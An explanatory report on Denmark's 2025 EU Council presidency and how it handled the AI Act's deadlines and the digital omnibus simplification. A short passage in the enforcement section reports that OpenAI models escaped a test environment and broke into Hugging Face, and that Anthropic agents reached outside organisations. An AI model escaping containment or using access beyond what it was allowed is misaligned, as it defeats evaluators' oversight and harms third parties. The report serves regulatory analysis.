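# Denmark's 2025 EU Council presidency: AI Act deadlines, digital simplification and the protection of minors online

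## What a Council presidency can do, and what Denmark planned

Denmark held the presidency of the Council of the European Union from 1 July to 31 December 2025. In the Council, ministers from the 27 member states negotiate and adopt EU laws together with the directly elected European Parliament. (The European Council, where heads of state and government meet, is a separate institution with its own permanent president.) Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months each, so each country's turn comes every thirteen and a half years.

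The Danish government had two main aims in digital policy for its presidency. It wanted lighter rules for business, including a later start for parts of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It also wanted stronger protection of children online, including compulsory age checks on social media. Both aims required new EU law, which a Council presidency cannot make by itself.

### What the chair controls

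Proposals pass through three levels in the Council. National officials first go through a proposal line by line in a working party. The member states' ambassadors, who meet in a committee known as Coreper, then take up whatever the officials could not settle. Ministers negotiate the remaining disputes, or approve without discussion what the ambassadors have agreed. The presidency chairs nearly all of these meetings. The main exception is the council of foreign ministers, which has a permanent chair.

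The treaties contain little about what the presidency may do, and most of its powers rest on custom. The General Secretariat of the Council's *Handbook of the Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (2018), an internal guide with no legal force, gives the fullest description. The presidency sets the calendar, draws up the provisional agenda of each meeting and writes the discussion papers that frame ministers' debates. When talks stall, it may propose a compromise on one point, on a whole text or on several laws at once.

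The presidency also knows more than any other participant in the negotiations. *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (Häge 2019), a review of the research, describes "confessionals", private talks in which each government tells the chair how far it is really willing to compromise. The presidency also represents the Council in the trilogues, the closed meetings where the Council, Parliament and Commission negotiate a common text. Almost every agreement on EU legislation between 2014 and 2016 came out of such meetings.

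The presidency's powers are limited. In nearly all fields, only the Commission, the EU's executive, may propose a law. The Council can ask it for a proposal but cannot write one itself. Most digital laws then need a qualified majority in the Council, which means at least 55 per cent of member states (15 of 27) with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Ministers generally need unanimity to change the Commission's text if the Commission rejects the change. Parliament must also accept the same text. The presidency needs the agreement of the ministers or the ambassadors before it issues any letter or statement that expresses a Council position.

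A presidency also has little time. National parliaments have eight weeks to examine a proposal before the Council may put it on an agenda for decision, except in urgent cases. This was a serious constraint for Denmark because the Commission published the digital omnibus, its package for simplifying EU digital laws, on 19 November 2025. The eight weeks ended in mid-January 2026, after Cyprus had taken over the presidency.

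A presidency has more freedom at the informal ministerial meetings it hosts, but those meetings cannot make decisions. The General Secretariat of the Council allows each presidency five of them, with no official agenda or formal conclusions, and any press release must make the lack of conclusions clear. The Jutland Declaration on protecting minors online, which ministers signed in Horsens, Denmark, in October 2025, was therefore not binding.

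### Neutral chair, national government

The handbook calls the presidency "by definition, neutral and impartial" and forbids it to favour its own preferences, but the next paragraph lets it choose political priorities for its six months. These rules are in some tension, and much of the research on the presidency examines how governments handle both.

Häge distinguishes the power to schedule from the power to shape the text. Other governments tolerate a chair that gives its favourite subjects more time, because the imbalance lasts six months at most and a country that cares about a file will work harder on it. They are less tolerant of a slanted compromise text, because it directly harms their interests and the harm outlasts the presidency.

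Presidencies have used their scheduling power both to promote and to delay policies. Finland spent its 1999 presidency getting a "northern dimension" into EU foreign policy, partly by putting it on the agendas of one council of ministers after another. In the same year, Germany delayed the formal adoption of a directive on scrapped cars that governments had informally agreed, and used the extra months to gather a blocking minority. Häge examined how long working parties met on each policy area between 1995 and 2014. In most areas, changes of presidency accounted for 10 to 35 per cent of the variation over time. That is a sizeable share, but the data did not directly measure what each presidency wanted, so some of it may have other causes.

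The evidence on whether a presidency can influence a law's text is harder to interpret. Statistical studies find that the country holding the presidency when a law passes gets an outcome closer to its own wishes than it otherwise would. But presidencies may bring the laws they already like to a vote and leave the rest for their successors, which would produce the same pattern. Most case studies find little influence over the text, and several describe presidencies that lost other governments' trust once those governments saw them as taking sides.

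Denmark's position in July 2025 fit this standard fairly comfortably. Its ministers had publicly argued for delaying the AI Act and for mandatory age verification before the Commission proposed either. The custom allows a presidency to set priorities by promoting ideas at that stage. Denmark's neutrality would have been harder to defend if it had gone on to draft the compromise texts on those points.

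### The AI Act as it stood

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people's safety and rights. It bans the riskiest practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. High-risk systems, the next tier, may go on the market only if they meet strict requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

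There are two kinds of high-risk system, and each had its own starting date. Annex III systems are those for uses listed in that annex of the law, such as hiring, exams and credit scoring. Annex I systems are part of products, such as medical devices or lifts, that already fall under EU product law and that an independent body must check before sale.

Below the high-risk tier, the law mainly requires that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot or when a realistic image or video is artificial. All other systems, such as spam filters, face almost no new duties.

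General-purpose AI models, the models behind chatbots, do not fit this scheme because the same model can serve both harmless and high-risk uses. The AI Act therefore sets separate duties for their providers, who must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the law classifies as having "systemic risk", must also test for and reduce serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

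These parts were to take effect in stages:

| Date | What was to start applying under the 2024 text |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans, and a duty on companies to make sure staff understand the AI they use |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose AI models; rules on supervisory authorities and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining law, including the requirements for Annex III systems and the openness duties |
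| 2 August 2027 | Requirements for Annex I systems; deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |

When Denmark's presidency began, the AI Act's bans already applied and the duties for general-purpose models were a month away. No ordinary legislative procedure could have changed the August 2025 date in that time. The August 2026 date was thirteen months away, and to move it, the Commission had to make a proposal and the Council and Parliament had to agree on it before then.

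### The programme and the July hearings

The Danish EU Presidency's official programme, *A strong Europe in a changing world* (2025), has two headings, "a secure Europe" and "a competitive and green Europe", and digital policy appears under both. The first heading covers the protection of children and young people online, along with disinformation and the responsibility of large technology companies. Simpler rules and digital competitiveness come under the second.

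The telecommunications chapter lists the harms Denmark wanted to address: harmful content, addictive algorithms, screen use, unethical business models, and the collection of data to profile young people. Denmark promised to focus on "enforcement of existing rules and future legislation", but the chapter does not specify which legislation. The consumer policy section adds a special focus on minors, and the justice chapter gives high priority to the EU's draft laws against child sexual abuse.

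The plans on competitiveness are more concrete. Denmark would propose Council conclusions, a formal but non-binding statement by ministers, on strengthening Europe's digital capabilities. It would follow up the Commission's coming package to simplify digital rules, and the programme singles out the rules on cybersecurity and data protection. It would also begin talks on a European Business Wallet, a tool for exchanging data between companies and authorities, and be ready for two further proposals, on telecoms networks and on cybersecurity. The Commission had not published any of these proposals by 1 July, so much of the Danish plan depended on when it would do so.

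The programme does not mention the AI Act, age verification or deepfakes, but Danish ministers raised all three within about two weeks.

On 15 July Caroline Stage Olsen, the Minister for Digital Affairs, presented her two priorities to the European Parliament's committee on the internal market and consumer protection. According to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of EU Council determined to regulate minors’ access*, they were digital competitiveness, where she thought the EU was falling behind, and the protection of minors online. The European Parliament's *Danish Presidency debriefs EP committees on priorities* (2025) reports that she supported postponing parts of the AI Act to give businesses, especially smaller ones, more time to comply. To protect minors, she wanted new rules on age verification, action against addictive design and firm enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA),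 the EU law on the duties of online platforms.

She repeated the two priorities the next day to the committee on industry, research and energy. Some members asked what the DSA meant for free speech and privacy, and others wanted less dependence on technology companies from outside Europe.

The programme and the speeches probably differ because they serve different purposes, not because of a change of mind. A presidency programme sets out what a neutral chair will bring up for discussion, and in July there was no proposal on either point to discuss. A minister before a committee can say what her own government would like to see.

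In an interview that same week, Stage Olsen argued that the Commission's simplification package should also cover the AI Act and the DSA (Kroet, 2025, *EU should simplify its AI Act and digital rulebook, says Danish minister*). "There are no sacred cows here", she said, and all 27 member states should review all the digital rules. Where it was possible to give companies clearer interpretations or fewer reporting demands, she said, "it would be stupid not to do so".

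She thus listed the DSA both as a law to enforce firmly and as one to simplify. These aims are compatible if simplification reduces paperwork without changing the duties towards children. She did not make that distinction in the interview, and at least some of those duties consist of assessments and reports.

Kroet also raised the suspicion that Europe was revising the AI Act to please Washington, since the US government and American technology companies had both criticised it. Stage Olsen denied any connection, saying Europe needed simpler rules "for our own sake, not for others". She acknowledged that the United States was an indirect factor, because Europe had to keep up. Her denial is hard to verify from outside, but there was also pressure from within Europe. Earlier in July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens, Philips and Mistral, had asked for a two-year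 pause.

Culture Minister Jakob Engel-Schmidt sought European support the same week for action against deepfakes, realistic AI-generated imitations of real people, and urged the EU to copy the rules Denmark was preparing, according to MLex's *Develop deepfake protection for individuals, Danish minister urges EU* (2025). He obtained a declaration on culture and media, signed by ministers from every member state except Hungary, which included the principle that citizens need protection against digital replicas made without their consent. Karttunen (2026), in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, notes that several governments thought the problem went beyond copyright law, the instrument Denmark had chosen. Denmark's own bill reached its parliament only in October 2026, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

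### How to judge a presidency

The number of laws passed during a presidency is a poor measure of its achievements, though governments like to cite it when their term ends. A law that passed in December 2025 may be mostly the work of Poland, which held the presidency before Denmark, and a file that Denmark opened may have come to a vote under Cyprus, which came next. Häge sets aside the many studies of whether a given presidency "succeeded" because their definitions of success are not comparable.

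It is more useful to assess a presidency's effect on agendas, positions and laws separately. A chair is best at setting the agenda, and succeeds at this if ministers and the Commission take up a subject that they would otherwise have left alone or reached later. Agreement on a position is harder to get, and its value depends on its form. A declaration from an informal meeting commits no one, Council conclusions carry some political weight, and only a negotiating mandate on a Commission proposal opens the way to a law. Changing the law itself is the strictest test, and the one Denmark had least control over, because the result also depended on the Commission, Parliament and later presidencies.

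## Handling the AI Act's deadlines for general-purpose models and high-risk systems

In July 2025 European industry asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models and its requirements for high-risk systems. The general-purpose duties began on schedule, while the high-risk requirements will now start in December 2027 at the earliest. The outcomes differed mainly because of timing and guidance. The general-purpose duties were about to start when industry made its request, and the code of practice that companies were waiting for came out that month, while the technical standards for high-risk systems were still not available.

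### The industry letter and the Commission's refusal

On 3 July, 46 chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, called for a pause, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). In the wording reproduced by the law firm Pinsent Masons, they urged the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They complained that the code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the duties for general-purpose models, had still not appeared, although it was due by 2 May. A few days earlier, 33 startup founders and investors had written that "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form", according to Caroli and Uuk's *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (2025).

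The Commission refused the next day. "There is no stop the clock, there is no grace period", its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Another spokesperson kept "all options" open for the simplification package due later in the year. The Commission kept to the August 2025 date but did not rule out changing the later ones.

By then a pause for general-purpose models was almost impossible. The AI Act set the start date, so only a new law could move it. The law firm Covington explained on its blog, Inside Global Tech, that Parliament's last plenary before the summer was in the week of 7 July and that the Council and Parliament would have had to finish negotiating before 10 July. Earlier in 2025 the EU had postponed its sustainability reporting rules in under seven weeks, one of its fastest legislative procedures ever. Even at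 that speed, the Commission would have needed to propose a pause by mid-June. It had not done so, and the Danish presidency could not propose one in its place.

### The code of practice and the start of the duties

The final code came out on 10 July, a week after the letter. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It contains twelve commitments in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* summarises. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. The safety chapter, for the most capable models, covers how to identify and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents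 and protect a model against attack.

On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, judged the code adequate. Providers could then use it to show compliance with the law, or choose another method. The duties began the next day. They apply to providers of models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 computing operations to train. This threshold comes from the Commission guidelines described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

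Companies had some reason to complain, since they got the final code only 23 days before the obligations started. Caroli and Uuk reply that the obligations come from the AI Act, which companies had known for a year, and that the code only helps them comply. Model providers had also attended drafting workshops that were closed to civil society. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that took part in the drafting, but the two are right that the obligations come from the Act.

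The 2024 law had also given companies something close to a grace period. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026 for new models and 2 August 2027 for models on the market before the duties began. According to EUbusiness, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, was to help providers comply during the first year. High-risk systems had no comparable year between the start of their duties and the first possible fine.

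### What the AI omnibus changed for these models

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which became law in July 2026, did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Its preamble justifies later dates for high-risk systems and four extra months for generative AI systems already on the market to start marking their output as artificial. The omnibus also made two smaller changes that affect model providers. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a type of binding Commission decision, though providers may still rely on a code assessed as adequate. Providers may now process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias in a model, which the AI Act previously allowed only for providers of high-risk systems.

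The larger change is in who supervises AI systems built on the models. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising a system when one company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and its underlying model. It also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. A chatbot from the company that trained its model therefore falls under the AI Office, while a hiring tool that another firm builds on the same model falls under a national authority. National authorities also remain responsible for several sensitive areas, including products under EU product law, critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems that police forces or banks provide.

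For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect business premises, order access to a system, make a company's promises legally binding and impose fines. If a national authority suspects a breach, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will.

### Enforcement in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to investigate model providers, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed 38 more. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the code, as had Mistral, whose chief executive had also signed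 the letter asking for a pause. X had accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta had not signed.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents model providers, describes a clear break with the cooperative approach of the first year. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

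In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's agents also reached outside organisations over the summer. In October the AI Office was examining both companies' incidents, while lawyers disputed how far the AI Act reached (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the office might open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). These would be the first formal cases under the rules for general-purpose models.

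The incidents also give some idea of the July 2025 decision's practical effect. A two-year pause would have delayed the duties until August 2027, so the Commission would have had no general-purpose rules to enforce when the agents broke out.

### What Denmark asked for

Denmark's written requests were narrower than the industry letter. The fullest early request is in the Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Comments on the upcoming Apply AI Strategy*, written in 2025 while the Commission was preparing a plan to spread the use of AI in business and government. The ministry put "stop the clock" in the heading of its first recommendation. It wanted a later date for high-risk obligations "unless the harmonised standards are finalised and approved in due time", but did not specify how long the delay should be.

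The ministry also objected to part of the AI Act's definition of "serious incidents", which providers of high-risk systems must report. The definition includes any breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Denmark wanted that part deleted because companies already face penalties under those laws, and a large number of notifications could distract authorities from the dangerous cases. It also asked for clearer guidance on how the AI Act fits with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

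There is no request for a later date for general-purpose models in these comments, in the paper Denmark presented in October 2025, or in the reported remarks of the minister, Caroline Stage Olsen. At a meeting of telecommunications ministers in June, she called for a general moratorium on new digital rules, according to heise online's *AI Regulation*, but that concerned future laws rather than duties already adopted. In July she supported postponing "parts" of the AI Act, but the published accounts do not record her saying which ones.

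Denmark's silence does not show that it opposed a pause for general-purpose models, since it may have seen no point in asking for one so late. But its argument was based on missing standards, and would have been hard to apply to general-purpose models once their code of practice was published.

### Late standards and Poland's "stop the clock"

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general. A provider must ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, and harmonised standards are supposed to spell out how to measure and document it. Authorities presume that a company following those standards complies with the law. Without them, each company has to devise its own method and risk a regulator rejecting it later. By mid-2025 the European standards bodies were behind schedule in producing the standards.

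Poland brought a possible remedy to the Council in the last month of its presidency. Its paper of 2 June, the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), collects ideas from a consultation that included a round table with thirteen industry associations and alliances. Stakeholders suggested reusing the "stop-the-clock" mechanism from the sustainability rules to postpone technology laws, including the AI Act, when compliance tools such as standards were not available. On 6 June, Polish state secretary Dariusz Standerski promoted the idea himself before the other ministers, as reported in Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*.

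A delay to the high-risk rules was already under discussion, with the Commission's cautious consent, before Denmark's presidency began. The Czech Republic had proposed two more years for some parts of the law that did not yet apply, and Germany was open to a delay because of the standards. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, warned that even discussing a delay made companies less willing to apply the rules, but she would not rule one out if the standards were late. She planned to decide by the end of August, according to RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*.

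### The Danish discussion note

Denmark consulted all 27 governments on the AI Act's implementation while the Commission was still deciding how to proceed. The presidency drew up a discussion note on 12 September for the telecommunications working party's meeting on 23 September (Austrian Parliament, *Discussion note on implementation of the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*, 2025). Denmark asked how the EU should respond to the late standards, which parts of the law it should simplify and what further support companies needed, especially smaller ones (Bertuzzi, *EU countries asked for input on AI Act's delays, simplification*, 2025). One question was whether the delay could justify a "pause".

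These were open questions, the kind a neutral chair may ask before a proposal exists. At the meeting, the presidency also gave Denmark's national experience some prominence by presenting the AI Act from the perspective of its own Agency for Digital Government.

Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act* reported in late September that governments disagreed about a delay. By October, the known supporters of a pause included Denmark, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal. Published accounts of the dispute do not name the opponents.

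Stage Olsen argued for a pause in remarks to Agence Europe on 10 October, reported by Stieffatre in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. "We don't have the right guidelines and standards for companies to comply with", she said, and she saw no point in the duties if companies could not comply. "It's our fault if we're not ready", she added. This is a good reason not to penalise companies for the EU's lateness, but it does not determine how long a pause should last, or whether it should end on a fixed date or when the standards are ready.

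### The case against delay

On 9 July 2025, 52 experts, academics and organisations wrote to the Commission opposing any attempt to delay or reopen the AI Act, according to EDRi's *Open letter* (2025). Irish MEP Michael McNamara found a delay acceptable but feared that a long one would make the law lose momentum.

The most practical objection to a delay concerned the national authorities that were to enforce most of the high-risk rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT), a digital rights organisation, held a round table on 22 September with regulators, NGOs and several governments. Some of these governments wanted a "limited and targeted" pause in the high-risk duties. CDT warned of a "vicious circle" in which talk of a delay could lead member states to put off naming their authorities.

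Later figures are consistent with that warning. A European Parliament briefing, cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, found that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for supervision, a step due by 2 August 2025. But talk of delay cannot be the whole explanation, because states had already missed the deadline when Denmark circulated its note. They may simply have been slow. Their lateness also helped the case for postponement, since the European Parliament and Council of the EU cited the missing authorities as well as the missing standards when they justified the new high-risk dates in 2026.

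In mid-September Bertuzzi reported that the Commission was considering postponing the high-risk duties, but in October Stieffatre still saw little interest in a delay, citing the Commission's refusal in July. On 19 November the Commission proposed the delay in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The new start date would depend on when standards and other support were ready, but would be no later than December 2027 for Annex III systems.

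## Simplifying the AI Act: Denmark's proposals, the digital omnibus and the final law

In October 2025 Denmark asked the Commission to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties by at least a year and to make several of them lighter. The law that took effect in July 2026 postpones them by 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I systems. Denmark's requests for lighter duties had mixed results. In spring 2026 the Danish government warned that some of the proposed simplification went too far.

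### The Danish paper of 14 October 2025

From 16 September to 14 October 2025, the Commission invited comments on its upcoming simplification package and received 513. The Danish Government (2025) replied as a national government, not as chair of the Council. Its reply, dated 14 October, made seven recommendations on the AI Act.

The first was the delay, which Denmark sought because it expected the harmonised standards to be at least a year late and the Commission's guidelines were also behind schedule. An extra year would give companies time to adapt once the standards existed, as the negotiators of the 2024 law had intended. Denmark also thought that a fairly near deadline would keep the standards bodies under pressure to finish.

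Denmark next recommended lighter requirements for small companies. A provider must write technical documentation before it sells a high-risk system, though small firms may do this in a simplified form. Denmark wanted small firms and start-ups to provide the documentation only on request. It also wanted to extend to them an exception that lets micro-enterprises meet parts of the quality-management requirements in a simpler way. It argued that few people are likely to use a small firm's system, so the risk is lower.

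That is only partly convincing, because a start-up's hiring software can wrongly reject thousands of applicants if one large employer buys it. It is also unclear whether Denmark expected small firms to keep the documentation ready or write it only on request. If they wrote it only on request, an authority investigating a problem might have to rely on records written after it occurred.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain organisations to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. Denmark wanted to drop this self-assessment for companies. The government argued that it overlaps with the impact assessment the GDPR already requires, and that small firms often lack the expertise to do it. National bodies that protect fundamental rights would supervise companies instead. The drawback is that these bodies would usually step in once a system was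 in use, while the assessment is meant to find problems earlier.

Three more requests would have cut duties that apply more widely:

- **Serious incidents.** Denmark repeated its digital ministry's request that providers should not have to report every breach of fundamental-rights law as a "serious incident".
- **AI literacy.** Denmark wanted to turn companies' duty to make sure that staff understand AI into non-binding advice, because companies did not know what level was "sufficient" and did too much for fear of breaking the law.
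- **Registration.** Providers must enter certain high-risk systems in an EU database before sale. Denmark proposed to abolish this step or limit it to essential, non-sensitive information.

Denmark wanted the GDPR's requirements to depend more on actual risk and to allow better access to data for training AI models. It cited a study that put the cost of compliance for Danish companies at close to €2 billion a year. It also wanted websites to be able to collect data for technical purposes and simple statistics without showing a cookie consent banner.

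### The Commission's flexible timetable

Under the Commission's proposal of 19 November, the start of the high-risk duties depended on a Commission decision that adequate support measures, such as standards and guidelines, were in place. The duties would begin six months after that decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I systems. If the decision came too late or never came, they would begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

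Two invented decision dates show how this would have worked:

| Scenario | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|
| Original 2024 law | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Denmark's minimum of one extra year | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Commission decides on 2 December 2026 | 2 June 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Commission decides on 2 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

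If the decision had come in December 2026, the six- and twelve-month periods would have ended before the latest dates, so they would have determined when the duties began. The duties would then have applied two months earlier than Denmark wanted for Annex III systems and eight months earlier for Annex I systems.

If the decision came in September 2027, the same periods would end in March and September 2028. Both would end after the latest dates, so the latest dates would apply instead. Annex III systems would get four months more than Denmark's minimum, and Annex I systems would get exactly the year it asked for.

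The Commission defended this design before national officials on 15 December. In its slides, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), it argued that the original fixed dates had not matched the time needed for preparations, and that the latest possible dates would still give companies some certainty. It also said that a decision after 2 June 2027 could no longer affect Annex III systems. By the same calculation, the cut-off for Annex I systems was 2 August 2027.

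Governments also asked what would happen if the standards were still missing in December 2027. The Commission replied that it was preparing guidelines for companies to use in the meantime and that the standards were voluntary. This weakens the argument that companies cannot comply without standards. But in late 2025 the guidelines were also late, so companies had neither the standards nor the guidelines.

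A flexible start would also have made it harder for companies to plan. In the first example, a provider of hiring software would have learned in December 2026 that its duties began in June 2027, after planning for any date up to December 2027. Denmark's fixed extra year avoided that problem, at the risk that the standards would be late again.

### What Denmark did as chair

Telecommunications ministers met on 5 December, sixteen days after the Commission published its package, but they did not negotiate the AI omnibus. Denmark's background note for the meeting, the Council of the EU's *Simplification and digitalisation* (2025), left the digital omnibus to the General Affairs Council, a different group of ministers. In the note, Denmark asked the telecommunications ministers which laws the Commission should examine next in its wider review of EU digital rules, and how to make enforcement less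 burdensome. It also called for realistic deadlines and for standards to be ready before the duties they support take effect.

The ministers welcomed the omnibus but agreed that "simplification should not lead to deregulation", according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 5 December 2025* (2025). They wanted to make existing laws easier to apply, especially for start-ups, without removing essential protection of privacy and fundamental rights.

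The ministers also adopted the conclusions on digital competitiveness that Denmark had promised in its programme. In the Council of the EU's *Conclusions on European Competitiveness in the Digital Decade* (2025), they committed to giving the simplification proposals their "full attention" and delivering swiftly, while keeping the main objectives of the laws. They called for regular "stress-tests" of digital legislation and closer cooperation between enforcement authorities. They took no position on when the high-risk duties should start.

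Much of the conclusions concerns digital sovereignty, broadly the EU's ability to develop and control the technologies it depends on. The ministers wanted more European capacity in semiconductors, quantum technology, cloud services and AI, but also open trade and cooperation with trusted partners. They asked the Commission to consider ways to reduce dependence on single suppliers, including open standards and targeted public procurement. They also called for common criteria for "sovereign" cloud services, partly because of foreign laws that apply outside their home countries. Germany pushed for more ambition, according to Europe.Table's *Member states demand that the EU build its own digital capacities* (2025).

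The detailed work on the AI omnibus took place in the Antici Group on Simplification, a Council working group of national officials. After a question session with the Commission on 1 December, 14 governments sent written comments, which the secretariat compiled in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus and Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2025). Denmark then scheduled a first exchange of views for 15 December. Its discussion paper, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025), put four questions to the member states:

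1. Do the AI Act's timelines need to be extended?
2. Should the start depend on support measures? Governments could accept the Commission's mechanism, accept it with a stronger role for member states or the AI Board, choose a timeline that did not depend on support measures, or propose something else.
3. How long should the extension be? The options were the Commission's dates, a longer delay, a shorter one or another solution.
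4. Should Annex I and Annex III systems have different dates?

All four questions concern the timetable, which was also Denmark's first request. The paper called it "of utmost importance to move as fast as possible", so the first question was hardly neutral. But any presidency would have had good reason to start with the timetable, because the original start date was less than eight months away. The options were also balanced, and a government that wanted a shorter delay could choose one. In Häge's terms, Denmark used its power over the schedule without changing the text.

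Denmark had little time to do more, because national parliaments were still examining the proposal and its presidency ended sixteen days after the meeting. The discussion paper described the exchange as preparation for Cyprus, which would write the first compromise text. Cyprus also had to settle the Council's position and negotiate with Parliament. Besides the timetable, the issues to be agreed were AI literacy, registration, relief for small firms and the AI Office's new powers.

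### From the Council position to the final law

Cyprus put the AI omnibus on the agenda of the group's first meeting under its presidency, on 9 January 2026. By February its second draft had replaced the flexible mechanism with fixed dates. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Denmark supported the change and wrote that a targeted extension should remain the omnibus's main objective. It also wanted the Commission to publish its guidance at least six months before the duties began. Ireland considered fixed dates essential for legal certainty.

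The same comments show a dispute that could have delayed the law. Spain wanted to add a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Ireland supported the idea, and Belgium supported it as long as it did not cause a delay. Finland opposed any additions that would push adoption closer to August.

In March the Council agreed a position that set fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 and added a ban of this kind. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March. Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April but disagreed about the product laws in Annex I, according to the legal news site Mondaq. They reached one in the early hours of 7 May, Agence Europe reported in *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).

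Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council adopted it on 29 June at a meeting of employment and social affairs ministers, as the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the high-risk duties for Annex III systems would have begun.

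The table compares Denmark's main requests with the Commission's proposal and the final text. The description of the final text comes from the European Parliament's summary of the main changes, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

| Denmark's request | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, as Parliament summarised it |
|---|---|---|
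| High-risk duties at least one year later | Flexible start, at the latest 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Fixed start on those two dates |
| Technical documentation from small firms only on request | Still required before sale; simplified form also open to slightly larger firms | Some relief for small firms extended to slightly larger ones |
| No Article 27 self-assessment for companies | No change | No change mentioned |
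| Narrower definition of "serious incident" | No change | No change mentioned |
| AI literacy as non-binding advice | Companies' duty replaced by a duty on the Commission and member states to encourage literacy | Not mentioned |
| Registration abolished or limited to essential information | Abolished only for systems in high-risk areas that the provider considers not to be high-risk | Simplified, with less information required |

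Denmark came closest to its goal on the deadlines. The Commission also took up its ideas on AI literacy and on simpler quality management for all small and medium-sized firms. The Commission did not exempt companies from the Article 27 assessment or narrow the definition of serious incidents, but it promised a template for the assessment and guidance on reporting serious incidents.

This does not prove that the Danish paper changed the Commission's mind, because the Commission had more than 500 other responses and several governments wanted a delay. Denmark's requests on data protection and cookies are in the other half of the digital omnibus, which was still under negotiation in September 2026. Ireland, which then held the Council presidency, was working on a revised compromise, according to IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026).

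### Did simplification become deregulation?

Consumer groups criticised the digital omnibus from the beginning. In *Consumer views on Digital Omnibus proposals*, a letter of 16 December 2025 to the member states' representations in Brussels, the European consumer organisation BEUC recalled the Commission's assurance that simplification would not bring a wave of deregulation, and said the proposals seemed to do the opposite.

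The Commission answered this objection in the proposal. It expected the amendments not to change the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights, because they altered neither which systems the law covers nor what high-risk systems must do. It estimated that they would save €297 million to €433 million. Supporters also objected to leaving the rules as they were. Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament, said in European Newsroom's *Simplification or setback* that "Europe cannot afford a digital rulebook that drains time, talent, and opportunity".

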